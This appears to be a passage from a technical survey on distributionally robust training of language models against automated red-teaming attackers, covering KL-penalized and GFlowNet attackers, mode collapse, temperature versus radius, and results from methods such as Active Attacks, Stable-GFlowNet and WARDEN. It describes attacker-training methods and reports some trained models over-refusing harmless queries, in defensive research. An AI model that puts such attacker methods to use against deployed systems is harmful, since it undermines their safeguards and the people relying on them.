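| Every distribution training can reach within its budget | What could another run of the same procedure find? | At least 0.60 |
| The convex hull of the attackers actually used | How bad is the worst mixture of attacks the defender has faced? | 0.60 |

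A large network can memorize a single text, so the first set contains distributions very close to a point mass on almost any prompt the attacker can write. Its worst case is in effect the single worst prompt, which nobody knows how to find. The sampling settings still limit the set. Yun and colleagues' attacker, for example, writes at most 20 tokens, which excludes longer prompts.

The equivalence argument uses the KL-penalized set. A penalty isn't strictly a set, because it only discourages distributions far from p_ref and excludes none within the support of p_ref. For a given defender, though, the tilt determines a ball, and the developer can describe what the ball contains without training an attacker.

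As with RP-DRO, no formula gives the distributions that training can reach. They depend on the training settings, the random seed and which prompts the attacker happened to try early. A developer can only sample from this set by repeating the training, and the three PPO runs show how different the samples can be.

The convex hull of attackers q_1, …, q_m contains every mixture Σ w_i q_i whose weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The expected loss of a mixture is the same weighted average of the attackers' separate losses, so the worst mixture is always the single attacker with the highest loss. A developer can therefore estimate the hull's worst case just by sampling prompts and scoring the answers, which isn't possible for the other three sets. The developer has to keep the attackers' results separate, because if four attackers never succeed and a fifth succeeds half the time, the pooled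 success rate is only 10%.

### Mode collapse as a correct answer

Without a penalty, the attacker maximizes E_q[ℓ(x, θ)], which is a weighted average of prompt losses. This average can't exceed the highest prompt loss, and it equals that loss only when all the weight is on prompts that share it. A point mass on the single worst prompt is therefore optimal. *AutoRed* (2025) also states the goal of red teaming as a maximum over individual prompts.

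When an attacker concentrates on one or a few kinds of prompt, developers call it mode collapse and usually attribute it to faulty training. Korbak and colleagues argue that the objective causes it. Even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, an attacker would put all its probability on the best prompt, because under this objective any probability on other prompts loses reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the objective, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability so that the trained model samples outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

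Collapse harms the outer minimization of DRO but not the inner maximization, where the point mass gives the correct worst-case loss. The defender trains on one failure, learns to refuse it, and then has no new failure to train on until the attacker finds the next one. In principle, the loop could work through every failure in turn, but each round takes many hours of computation, and the developer stops with most kinds of failure unaddressed.

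A KL penalty helps, though perhaps less than the theory suggests. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalized problem has a unique solution, which gives every outcome a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the adversary can't collapse. But a nonzero probability can be very small. If the temperature in the four-type example falls to 0.01, the tilt gives the known attack style a weight of about two parts in ten trillion, so no developer would ever see a prompt in that style.

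The penalty does protect variety of wording. Suppose the reference model spreads its 3% for the rephrasing evenly over 1,000 different wordings, all with a loss of 0.90. At τ = 0.1, an attacker that uses only one of them has a penalized loss of −0.14, while one that uses all 1,000 equally has 0.549, so the penalty strongly favours using many wordings. Adding the other three types of prompt, in the best proportions, only raises this to 0.561, so the penalty gives the attacker very little reason to vary the kind of attack.

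Trained attackers behave much like this. Yun and colleagues found that prompts from earlier methods could be far apart in embedding distance and still belong to a single hazard category. Ding and colleagues compared RedTopic with CALM, an earlier attacker that is also rewarded for novel wording. Their token variety was similar, at 0.219 and 0.209, but RedTopic scored 0.139 for topic variety and CALM only 0.011.

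Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles. They measured the share of cells an attacker reached before and after training with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, on a reward that included a KL penalty. Training made the attacks more effective, but coverage fell against all three defenders, from 60% to 58%, from 69% to 58% and from 73% to 68%.

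The penalty also can't preserve variety that the reference model never had. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity on planning tasks declines continuously without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy, and it helps only if the base model is already reasonably capable.

### What different attackers aim for

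Some attackers aim for a whole distribution of prompts instead of the highest reward. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model trained to produce outcomes with probability proportional to a reward. A common way to train one is to minimize

(log Z + log q(x) − log R(x))²,

where R(x) is now whatever reward the developer chooses and Z is a number learned during training. If this is zero for every prompt, then q(x) = R(x)/Z.

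The implications for DRO depend on R. Yun and colleagues set R(x) = p_ref(x) exp(score/τ), with τ = 0.1 as in the example above, so their GFlowNet targets the same exponential tilt as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. An exact GFlowNet attacker and an exact KL-penalized one would therefore sample from the same distribution, and any differences in practice come from training.

Kwon and colleagues make the probability proportional to the judge's score itself. This target also solves a penalized problem, though a different one. For R(x) > 0 and any q,

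E_q[log R(x)] − E_q[log q(x)] = log Z − KL(q||R/Z).

The best q is therefore proportional to R. The second term on the left is the entropy of q, which is largest when all prompts are equally likely. In DRO terms, the adversary's payoff is the logarithm of the score, the temperature is 1, and the centre is a uniform distribution over all the prompts the attacker may write.

With a uniform centre, gibberish can take nearly all the weight, because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sentences. Kwon and colleagues report that toxicity classifiers often give gibberish scores of around 0.2 to 0.3. If a gibberish string scores 0.25, a real attack scores 0.90, and there are a million such strings for each real attack, the attacks get about four millionths of the weight. When Kwon and colleagues trained on the score alone, they found no successful attacks. This may be because the target itself is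 almost all gibberish, though they attribute it to getting stuck in local minima. Their fluency filter fixes the problem by removing gibberish from the set. With a standard GFlowNet, the filter gave 67 distinct successful attacks, compared with 14 from multiplying the score by p_ref.

Quality-diversity methods decide in advance which kinds of attack to cover. Wang and colleagues define 154 cells, each combining a risk category with an attack style, and keep the highest-scoring prompts found for each cell, so a very effective attack in one cell can't push out a weaker attack in another. They train four attackers, each responsible for some of the attack styles. At every step, an attacker is given a cell, and its reward is the judge's score multiplied by the probabilities that the prompt has the requested style and that the exchange belongs to the requested risk category. The adversary therefore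 chooses the prompts within each cell but not how often the cell comes up, which the developer sets.

The next table shows what each attacker would write in the four-type example if it reached its target exactly. Each type counts as a single prompt and, for the quality-diversity attacker, as its own cell.

| Attacker | Ordinary | Borderline | Known attack style | Rephrasing | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
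| Maximizes the reward with no penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| KL penalty, or a GFlowNet aimed at the tilt, τ = 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.104 | 0.891 | 0.864 |
| GFlowNet in proportion to the score | 0.006 | 0.062 | 0.373 | 0.559 | 0.733 |
| Quality-diversity, equal cells | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.403 |

The defender's expected loss falls as the attacker spreads its prompts more evenly. An attacker with a lower success rate may therefore be more useful for training, and success rates from different kinds of attacker aren't comparable measures of the worst case.

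On three defenders with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues' method filled 96% to 98% of the cells, compared with 74% to 80% for a GFlowNet. A cell counts as filled even if its best prompt rarely works, so they also added up the best score from each cell. This total was 22% to 29% higher than the GFlowNet's, and their method stayed ahead when a different language model relabelled the attack styles. The developer still chooses the list of cells, so a kind of attack that the list doesn't distinguish has no cell of its own.

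### Active Attacks

The tilt moves when the defender changes, and Yun and colleagues use this to find new attacks. Every 1,000 steps, they fine-tune the defender on the prompts found so far, which lowers the reward for those attacks. They then reset the attacker to p_ref and clear its memory of earlier prompts so that it searches elsewhere for failures. This adds about 6% to the training time. They fine-tune the final defender on the pooled prompts from all rounds, so its training data are a mixture of prompts from several attackers.

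The printed examples from the method cover six of the classifier's 11 hazard categories, while those from each earlier method fall into a single category. Diversity levelled off after about five rounds.

In their main test, they fine-tune a defender on one method's prompts and attack it with another's. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four defenders with three runs each.

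| Source of the fine-tuning prompts | Plain GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 89% |
| REINFORCE | 37% | 55% |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 39% | 49% |
| Plain GFlowNet | 2% | 28% |
| Active Attacks | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A defender fine-tuned on the plain GFlowNet's prompts resists them almost completely but still fails on more than a quarter of the prompts from Active Attacks. A defender fine-tuned on prompts from Active Attacks rarely fails on the plain GFlowNet's, which suggests that Active Attacks found most of what the plain GFlowNet found and much more. The plain GFlowNet's weakness shows only after fine-tuning, and against untrained defenders it looks like the stronger attacker.

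In tests on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the defender trained on GFlowNet prompts, and the GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the defender trained on Active Attacks prompts. The abstract describes this as an improvement in the success rate "from 0.07% to 31.28%", a gain of more than 400 times, but the two rates come from different attackers against differently trained defenders. The 31.28% also has a standard deviation of about 26 points over three runs, so the asymmetry is much better established than its size.

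The prompts transferred well between models. Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 prompts by attacking the small Qwen model, then fine-tuned nine other models on them, with up to 70 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models resisted 97.5% to 99.4% of the test attacks, compared with 56% to 99.7% after fine-tuning on GFlowNet prompts. However, the test attacks came from the same group of methods and included Active Attacks itself. The Qwen model's scores on six general benchmarks barely changed, but none of those benchmarks measures over-refusal.

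### Stable-GFlowNet

Kwon and colleagues keep the target of an ordinary GFlowNet and change how the attacker learns it. The number Z is hard to estimate when there are so many possible prompts, and a bad estimate makes the training unstable. They avoid it by comparing two prompts at a time:

(log(q(x₁)/q(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂)))².

Z is the same for both prompts, so it cancels. If x₁ and x₂ are independent samples from q, the average of this loss is twice the variance of log q(x) − log R(x). This average is zero only if the difference is constant across all prompts to which q gives nonzero probability. Kwon and colleagues prove that if q gives every prompt nonzero probability, q must then be proportional to R.

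The proviso matters because the attacker supplies its own training samples. Suppose an attacker in the four-type example matches the scores perfectly on the first three types but writes the rephrasing only once in a million prompts. Its average loss is about 0.0004, even though the rephrasing should make up more than half of its output. A training loss near zero is therefore no evidence that the attacker has found every type of failure. A buffer of earlier successful prompts, which Kwon and colleagues also use, reduces the problem for failures the attacker has already found.

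With the fluency filter, the attacker found 67 distinct attacks when trained with the standard loss and 108 with the pairwise loss. Ignoring pairs with nearly equal scores, where the difference may be only noise, raised the count to 121. The standard and pairwise losses have the same optimum, so the gain from 67 to 108 comes entirely from how training approaches that optimum.

In the main comparison, each attacker wrote 1,024 prompts. Kwon and colleagues grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity and counted each group as one distinct attack. They also fine-tuned the defender on each method's prompts and attacked it again.

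| Attacker | Success on the original defender | Distinct attacks | Success after fine-tuning on GFlowNet prompts | Success after fine-tuning on Stable-GFlowNet prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 | 0.03% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 4.7% | 0.03% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 22.5% | 0.75% |

The three success rates on the original defender are almost the same, but the number of distinct attacks ranges from 3 to 134. That count depends on the choice of embedding model and similarity threshold, and Yun and colleagues found that prompts with different embeddings can still be the same kind of attack. The results after fine-tuning don't depend on either choice, and they are consistent with the count.

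Transfer to defenders the attackers had never seen was less consistent. Against a Gemma model, Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 15% of the time and the ordinary GFlowNet 11%. Against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the ordinary GFlowNet succeeded 32% of the time and Stable-GFlowNet 15%, but the standard deviations were 32 and 17 points, respectively. The ordinary GFlowNet's successes there included only 6 distinct attacks, compared with 52 for Stable-GFlowNet, so a developer who chose the attacker by success rate alone would have had far fewer distinct attacks to train the defender on.

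## How radius and temperature trade average loss against worst-case loss

A KL-penalized adversary has a temperature τ, but most guarantees in DRO concern a fixed radius ρ. A developer who sets one needs to know what it implies for the other, and how much training against a harsher adversary raises the loss on ordinary prompts.

### From a temperature to a radius

The radius that a temperature implies is the KL divergence of its exponential tilt q_τ from p:

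ρ(τ) = KL(q_τ||p) = E_{q_τ}[ℓ(x, θ)]/τ − log E_p[exp(ℓ(x, θ)/τ)].

In the four-type example, τ = 0.5 gives 0.0378/0.5 − 0.0595, which is about 0.016 nats.

*Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) shows how the radius changes with the temperature τ. With b = 1/τ and ψ(b) = log E_p[exp(bℓ)], the radius is bψ′(b) − ψ(b), and its derivative with respect to b is bψ″(b). Since ψ″(b) is the variance of the loss under the tilted distribution, the radius always grows as the temperature falls, unless every prompt has the same loss.

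The expected loss under the tilt, ψ′(b), grows at the rate ψ″(b) as b increases. Dividing this by the radius's growth rate, bψ″(b), gives 1/b, or τ, so the temperature is the slope of the worst-case loss as a function of the radius. The worst-case loss rises by 0.5 per nat at τ = 0.5, but by only 0.1 per nat at τ = 0.1. Because τ falls as the radius grows, the first hundredths of a nat raise the worst-case loss much more than later ones do.

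The relation between τ and ρ depends on the losses, which change during training. For example, the defender may get better on the known attack style while its other losses stay the same.

| Loss on the known attack style | Radius implied by τ = 0.1 | Temperature needed for a radius of 2.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.047 |
| 0.10 | 0.057 | None |

Halving the loss shrinks the implied radius by a factor of ten. In the last row, a tenth of the data shares the highest loss, so even a temperature near zero gives a tilt with a divergence of only log 10, about 2.30 nats.

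The adversary weakens as the defender's losses even out if the temperature is fixed, whereas with a fixed radius it continues to shift the prompt distribution as far as the radius allows. Late in training, a fixed-radius adversary may therefore magnify small differences in loss that are mostly noise. However, a developer who wants a bound over a stated set needs a fixed radius. Jin and colleagues keep the radius fixed by solving for the temperature again at every training step.

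The effect of a temperature also depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying every loss by ten doesn't change the worst-case distribution in a ball of fixed radius, but with a fixed temperature it has the same effect on that distribution as dividing the temperature by ten. So a temperature of 0.1 for a judge's score between 0 and 1 isn't comparable with 0.1 for a loss made of log-probabilities.

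When an attacker rewrites seed prompts, using one temperature for all seeds creates a similar problem, because each seed then has a different radius. The radius is large for a request whose success depends heavily on its wording, and close to zero for one that works equally well however the attacker phrases it. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) considers a related case in reinforcement learning, where the adversary may change the transition probabilities within a separate KL ball for each state-action pair. Each pair then has its own best temperature, which the method finds by bisection and keeps within set limits.

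### The small-radius approximation

When the radius is small, the worst-case loss depends almost entirely on the mean and variance of the losses. Write μ and V for the mean and variance under p. At a high temperature,

log E_p[exp(ℓ/τ)] ≈ μ/τ + V/(2τ²).

Putting this into the dual form, τ log E_p[exp(ℓ/τ)] + τρ, gives

μ + V/(2τ) + τρ.

The minimum over τ is at τ = √(V/(2ρ)), where the worst-case loss is approximately

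μ + √(2ρV).

Quadrupling a small radius therefore doubles the added loss. Lam also derives the next term, ρκ₃/(3V), where κ₃ = E_p[(ℓ − μ)³] measures how lopsided the losses are. In the example, V is about 0.0040 and κ₃ is about 0.0019.

| | KL radius 0.016 | KL radius 2.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact worst-case loss | 0.038 | 0.466 |
| μ + √(2ρV) | 0.035 | 0.18 |
| With Lam's next term | 0.038 | 0.66 |
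| Exact temperature | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| √(V/(2ρ)) | 0.35 | 0.026 |

At the larger radius, the simple formula gives less than half of the worst-case loss. Adding the next term raises the estimate to 0.66, which is impossible because no prompt in the data has a loss above 0.60. The expansion fails because a single rare type of prompt provides most of the variance in the losses, as is likely in safety data.

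For a chi-squared ball, the corresponding formula is μ + √(ρV), which is exact while all the weights are nonnegative. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, express this as a condition on the losses. In this notation, √ρ times the gap between the mean and the lowest loss must not exceed the standard deviation. The example meets this condition up to a radius of about 20, where the weight on ordinary prompts reaches zero and the worst-case loss is 0.31. Beyond that radius, the true worst case is lower than the formula, but by no more than ρ times the range of the losses.

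Beyond that point, training on the formula would reward the defender for failing more often on ordinary prompts, because this makes the losses more even. The true worst-case loss never falls when a prompt's loss rises. It is also convex whenever the prompt losses are, whereas the 2024 survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that minimizing a mean–variance objective can be NP-hard even for convex losses. This advantage doesn't apply to a neural network, whose loss isn't convex in its parameters.

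Recomputing the temperature as √(V/(2ρ)) at every step keeps the radius roughly constant and takes little compute. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Faury, Tanielian et al., 2019) applied this method to systems that learn which action to take from logs of past decisions, and compared it with a fixed temperature on four datasets, averaging over 20 runs. The adaptive version had a lower test error on all four, by 15% on one and by less than 2% on the others. These are average errors, so they don't show how either version performs in the worst case. The formula can also set the temperature too low when losses are skewed. In the example, it gives 0.35 for an intended radius of 0.016, but tilting at that temperature produces a divergence of 0.044, nearly three times the target.

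### Choosing how much robustness to buy

A little robustness often adds almost nothing to the average loss. The gradient of the average loss is zero at the parameters that minimize it, so a small step away raises the average loss only in proportion to the square of the step size. The variance of the loss usually has a nonzero gradient there, so the same step can lower the variance in proportion to the step size.

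Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, prove this for performance on new data when rewards are concave and samples are large. In a portfolio example, a penalty on divergence cut the variance of the investor's utility by 42% and its mean by only 0.07%. In a model that classifies breast tumours, one setting cut the variance by 33% and slightly improved the mean. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) proves a related result, that lowering the temperature slightly from infinity reduces the variance of the losses in simple models such as logistic regression.

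However, the theorem doesn't cover large amounts of robustness, which safety developers usually want because they are guarding against large changes in the prompts. In Gotoh and colleagues' experiments, each further increase in robustness reduced the variance by less and worsened the mean by more.

Common rules for choosing the radius don't fit this purpose well either. Faury and colleagues give one based on sampling error, which at 95% confidence sets the radius to about 1.9/n nats for n examples. With 10,000 prompts, that is 0.0002 nats, and the worst-case loss in the example rises only from 0.024 to 0.025. A radius this small accounts for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative, but not for a user who sets out to find failures.

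Tuning the radius for the best average on new data can also fail, because in the portfolio example the average was best with no robustness at all. Gotoh and colleagues recommend computing the mean and variance of the reward on resampled data for several settings, then choosing from the resulting curve. A developer could similarly train at several temperatures and plot the average loss on ordinary prompts against the loss on prompts from an attacker not used in training.

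### The statistical cost of a low temperature

An adversary that reweights data concentrates the training signal on fewer prompts. With likelihood ratios r(x), a weighted average over n prompts is about as noisy as an equal average over n/E_p[r(x)²] prompts. The effective share of the sample is therefore

1/E_p[(q(x)/p(x))²],

which also equals 1/(1 + chi-squared divergence). In the four-type example, it is 95% at τ = 0.5 but only 1.7% at τ = 0.1. A batch of 64 prompts then has an effective size of about one. Matching the precision of 64 equally weighted prompts would take about 3,700.

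Small batches also make the worst-case loss look lower than it is. At τ = 0.1, most of the weight belongs on prompts in the known attack style, but 53% of batches of 64 contain none. The adversary's expected loss averages about 0.26 over batches, compared with 0.466 on the full dataset.

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) prove in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this bias is never upward for CVaR and chi-squared balls, so the worst-case loss on random batches is, on average, no higher than on the full data. They also show that for convex losses, the number of gradient computations CVaR needs to reach a given accuracy can grow like 1/α. CVaR at 1% could therefore need 100 times as many as ordinary training.

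In their own experiments, they trained linear classifiers on images and found the bias negligible even with batches of ten. The size of the bias evidently depends on how rare the important failures are, and a developer can measure it by computing a finished model's worst-case loss on batches of different sizes.

A low temperature makes the optimization harder even without sampling noise. The curvature of the tilted loss includes 1/τ times the variance of the prompts' gradients under the tilt. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* proves that for smooth, strongly convex losses, the largest curvature grows in proportion to 1/τ as τ approaches zero. Gradient descent needs correspondingly smaller steps to remain stable. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that methods that alternate between updating the weights and the model, clip values, or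 use small batches solve only an approximate version of the min-max problem.

With a trained attacker, the developer samples prompts directly from q, so the defender's update doesn't lose effective sample size. But the attacker still has to learn q, and a low temperature makes mode collapse more likely.

### The share of attacker prompts

A developer who trains on both ordinary and attacker prompts has another control, the share α that comes from the attacker. The training distribution is

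q_α = (1 − α)p + αq,

and its expected loss is the same weighted average of the two losses. With α = 0.2, the nominal loss of 0.024 and the attacker loss of 0.864 from the earlier example give

0.8 × 0.024 + 0.2 × 0.864 = 0.192.

The attacker writes only a fifth of the prompts, but they account for 90% of the loss.

The temperature determines which prompts the attacker writes, and α determines how much weight they get. Each prompt in the dataset keeps at least 1 − α of its original weight, whatever the attacker writes. By comparison, tilting the dataset itself at τ = 0.1 cuts the weight of ordinary prompts from 0.90 to 0.19.

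The mixture's total variation distance from p is at most α, because only that share of the probability has changed. Its KL divergence from p is still infinite in the example, because p gives the rephrasings zero probability. A developer who measured the shift by KL divergence would get infinity whether the share was 20% or 0.1%, though the two are very different training sets.

If losses lie between 0 and 1, changing the prompt distribution by a total variation distance of α can raise the expected loss by at most α. With α = 0.2, even an attacker that wrote only rephrasings would give a mixed loss of 0.199, barely above 0.192. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues need a bounded loss for a similar argument about their method, and they suggest clipping the loss to keep it bounded. Clipping would matter for the cross-entropy of a refusal, which has no upper bound, but a probability of harmful answers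 already lies between 0 and 1.

A low mixed loss also limits both of its parts. If the mixed loss is m, the nominal loss is at most m/(1 − α) and the attacker loss is at most m/α. With α = 0.2 and m = 0.02, these limits are 0.025 and 0.10. The limit on attacker loss is too loose to be useful when α is very small, as is the limit on nominal loss when α is close to 1.

### WARDEN

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tested several of these choices on language models. WARDEN, published in May 2026, is their method of reweighting perturbed embeddings with a KL adversary. It takes the perturbed examples from an existing method of continuous adversarial training and replaces the average of their losses with

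max over KL(q||p) ≤ ρ of {E_q[ℓ] − κ KL(q||p)},

where p gives equal weight to every example in the batch. The dual form is

min over λ ≥ 0 of {λρ + (λ + κ) log E_p[exp(ℓ/(λ + κ))]}.

The objective contains both a radius ρ and a penalty, and the effective temperature is λ + κ. The slope of the dual objective in λ is ρ minus the divergence of the current tilt. The best λ is therefore the value at which that divergence equals ρ, or 0 if the tilt at temperature κ is still inside the ball. So κ is the minimum temperature, which also keeps the calculation stable.

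Zhang and colleagues set λ in two main ways. The learned version starts at λ = 5 and updates λ by gradient descent along with the model. The optimized version solves for the best λ on every batch.

They applied WARDEN to three base methods on four models: Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. CAT and CAPO are the standard and preference-based versions of Xhonneux and colleagues' continuous training, and only CAT includes a separate loss on ordinary conversations. MixAT combines perturbed embeddings with adversarial text. The table gives the score on 40 harmless queries and the attack success rate, averaged over plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people and two automated attacks. All figures are percentages. The CAT and CAPO baselines are retrained versions, while the MixAT baselines are released models.

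| Model and base method | Attack success: base | Learned λ | Optimized λ | Harmless score: base | Learned λ | Optimized λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 90 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 55 | 47.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.3 | 0 | – | 97.5 | 100 | – |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 38.6 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95 | 95 |
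| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 85 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 | 0 | 4.5 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 3.1 | 1.3 | – | 90 | 100 | – |

Attack success fell in every row except the one where it was already zero. The largest drop was on Mistral-7B with CAPO, where the harmless score hardly changed. But the improved model still complied with 32.5% of plain harmful requests. CAT without reweighting did better, at 10.0% on average, so the choice of base method mattered more than the reweighting.

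Two models became much less useful. Zephyr-7B's harmless score fell from 97.5 to 47.5 under CAPO with the optimized λ, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 100 to 65 under CAT with the learned λ. Zephyr-7B's scores on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by only about two or three points, so most of its decline in usefulness would not have shown up on those tests.

Zhang and colleagues used only 40 harmful behaviours because the automated attacks take a lot of compute, so one extra success on plain requests raises the success rate for those requests by 2.5 points. They don't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, but their two versions of CAT on Llama-3-8B give some indication. The version released by CAT's developers had an attack success rate of 1.3% and a harmless score of 85, while the one retrained from public code had 6.3% and 100. Many of the smaller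 differences in the table are no larger than the gaps between these two versions, though the falls to 47.5 and 65 are larger.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the radius on Mistral-7B, using CAPO and the optimized λ. Attack success was lowest near ρ = 0.1 and rose again at larger radii, while the general scores stayed about the same. They suggest that a larger radius puts too much weight on a few examples. A radius of 0.1 reweights the batch fairly mildly. In that range, the chi-squared divergence is about twice the KL divergence, so the effective share of the batch would be roughly 80%. The best radius ranged from 0.05 to 0.8 across models and methods.

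A second comparison on Mistral-7B varied only the handling of λ. Average attack success was 53.6% with λ fixed at 5, 36.9% with the learned λ (38.6% in the main results) and 20.6% with the optimized λ. One would expect this order from the relation between temperature and radius. As training makes the losses more even, the adversary needs a lower temperature to reach the same radius, and the optimized λ did fall quickly.

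Other parts of the comparison are harder to explain. A fixed λ of 5 was worse than plain CAPO, at 53.6% against 44.1%, although a high temperature should give nearly equal weights and so nearly the same model. Under the published update rule, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a radius of 0.1, the learned λ can fall by at most 0.0001 per step, so it would take 10,000 steps to go from 5 to 4. Unless the optimizer rescaled its gradients and so moved λ faster, the fixed and learned versions should have been almost identical, and much of the 17-point gap between them would be chance. The advantage of the optimized version is larger and has a clear mechanism, but it also needs repeated runs.

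### Real conflict or poor optimization

When robust training makes a model worse on ordinary prompts, low average loss and low worst-case loss may conflict, or the training may have missed a model that achieves both. The two aims do conflict when a researcher and a criminal send the same text. They can also conflict across different prompts if the model is too small. In other cases, such as RP-DRO's five-point drop in average accuracy on the abusive tweets, the cause is less clear.

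Exact solutions satisfy two inequalities that help to separate these explanations. Let θ₀ minimize the average loss L, and let θ_ρ minimize the worst-case loss W_ρ over a ball of radius ρ. Then

L(θ₀) ≤ L(θ_ρ) and W_ρ(θ_ρ) ≤ W_ρ(θ₀),

simply because each is the best at its own objective. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) analyses the same trade-off for a temperature, with the average loss at one extreme and the highest loss at the other.

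A developer can check both inequalities by computing L and W_ρ for both trained models on the same training prompts. If the robust model has the higher worst-case loss, training failed to optimize its objective, and its poor average loss is not evidence for or against a conflict. If its worst-case loss is lower on the training prompts but higher on new prompts from the same source, the model has overfitted to the prompts with high weights. A real conflict is the likely explanation only if both inequalities hold with a clear gap and persist with larger batches, longer training and new random seeds. Repeating the comparison with a larger model would then show whether limited capacity causes the conflict.

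In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a larger radius raised attack success and left the general scores about the same. This looks more like overfitting or poor optimization than a trade of usefulness for safety, which should have lowered both attack success and the general scores.

The falls in harmless scores need a different explanation. WARDEN's ambiguity set contains only reweightings of harmful prompts, so neither its average loss nor its worst-case loss measures over-refusal. CAPO has no dataset of harmless requests either, and only its comparison with the original model discourages it from refusing everything. Zephyr-7B's fall to 47.5 could therefore come from an objective that leaves out part of what the developer wants.

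Another result on the same model, Zephyr-7B, is good evidence that the fall was avoidable. With MixAT as the base method, WARDEN reached 0% attack success and a harmless score of 100, so the two aims don't conflict on these small tests. The evidence from Llama-3-8B is almost as good, with 1.3% attack success and a harmless score of 100 for the MixAT version.

However, MixAT uses different training data and a different loss, so its success doesn't show that CAPO's optimization failed. A developer could check whether it did by computing CAPO's training objective at the MixAT model's parameters. If the value is lower than the one CAPO's own training reached, that training missed a better solution. If it is higher, the over-refusing model scores better on CAPO's objective, and a better optimizer wouldn't help.

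Comparing the gradients of the average and worst-case losses gives a local test of whether a model has reached the best achievable trade-off, using only that model. Some small step lowers both losses unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. If such a step exists, the model has not reached that trade-off. At a low temperature, though, estimating the worst-case gradient well enough may take thousands of prompts, because so few of them carry most of the weight.

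## Which prompts the attacker's support covers

A language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so an attacker's formal support includes almost any prompt that its length limit and sampling settings allow. Its effective support is far smaller and contains only the prompts it writes often enough for the defender to train on. The defender can improve on other prompts only by generalizing, as it does with prompts missing from a dataset.

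### The cost of reaching rare prompts

Let A be any set of prompts, such as all those in one language, and let p_ref(A) be the total probability that the reference model gives them. Suppose an attacker q writes only prompts in A. For each of these prompts, p_ref(x) = p_ref(A) p_ref(x|A), so

KL(q||p_ref) = log(1/p_ref(A)) + KL(q||p_ref(·|A)).

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when the attacker keeps the reference model's relative probabilities within A. An attacker that generates only prompts in A therefore has a KL divergence of at least log(1/p_ref(A)) nats from the reference model.

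If the reference model writes a prompt from A once in a billion times, an attacker that writes only prompts from A needs a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from the reference model. At τ = 0.1, this lowers the attacker's objective by 2.07. If the defender's loss is 0.9 higher on A than on all other prompts, switching to A raises the expected loss by at most 0.9, which offsets only 9 nats.

The best attacker still writes prompts from A, but rarely. The exponential tilt multiplies the odds of A by e⁹, about 8,100, so A's share rises from one in a billion to about eight in a million. A developer who draws 10,000 prompts from this attacker has about an 8% chance of seeing at least one from A.

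The next table shows how rare a set can be and still get half of the attacker's weight, if the loss is 0.9 on that set and zero elsewhere.

| Temperature | Nats that the loss can offset | Rarest set that gets half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1 in 7 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 1 in 66 million |
| 0.04 | 22.5 | 1 in 6 billion |

Halving a low temperature roughly squares the rarity that the attacker can reach, but low temperatures also encourage mode collapse.

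These figures are optimistic, because an attacker usually has easier failures to exploit. Suppose the reference model in the four-type example also wrote, once in a billion prompts, a fifth type on which the defender always fails. At τ = 0.1, the tilt would give this type a share of about eight in 100 million, because the rephrasing has nearly as high a loss and is 30 million times as common. Even if training cut the loss on the other four types to zero, the fifth type's share would be only about two in 100,000.

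The attacker also has to sample prompts from A during training. A run that samples a million prompts from the reference model has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including one. Actual training may have a better chance, because each update also changes the probability of similar prompts. The attacker can then move toward A in steps, if the intermediate prompts also succeed.

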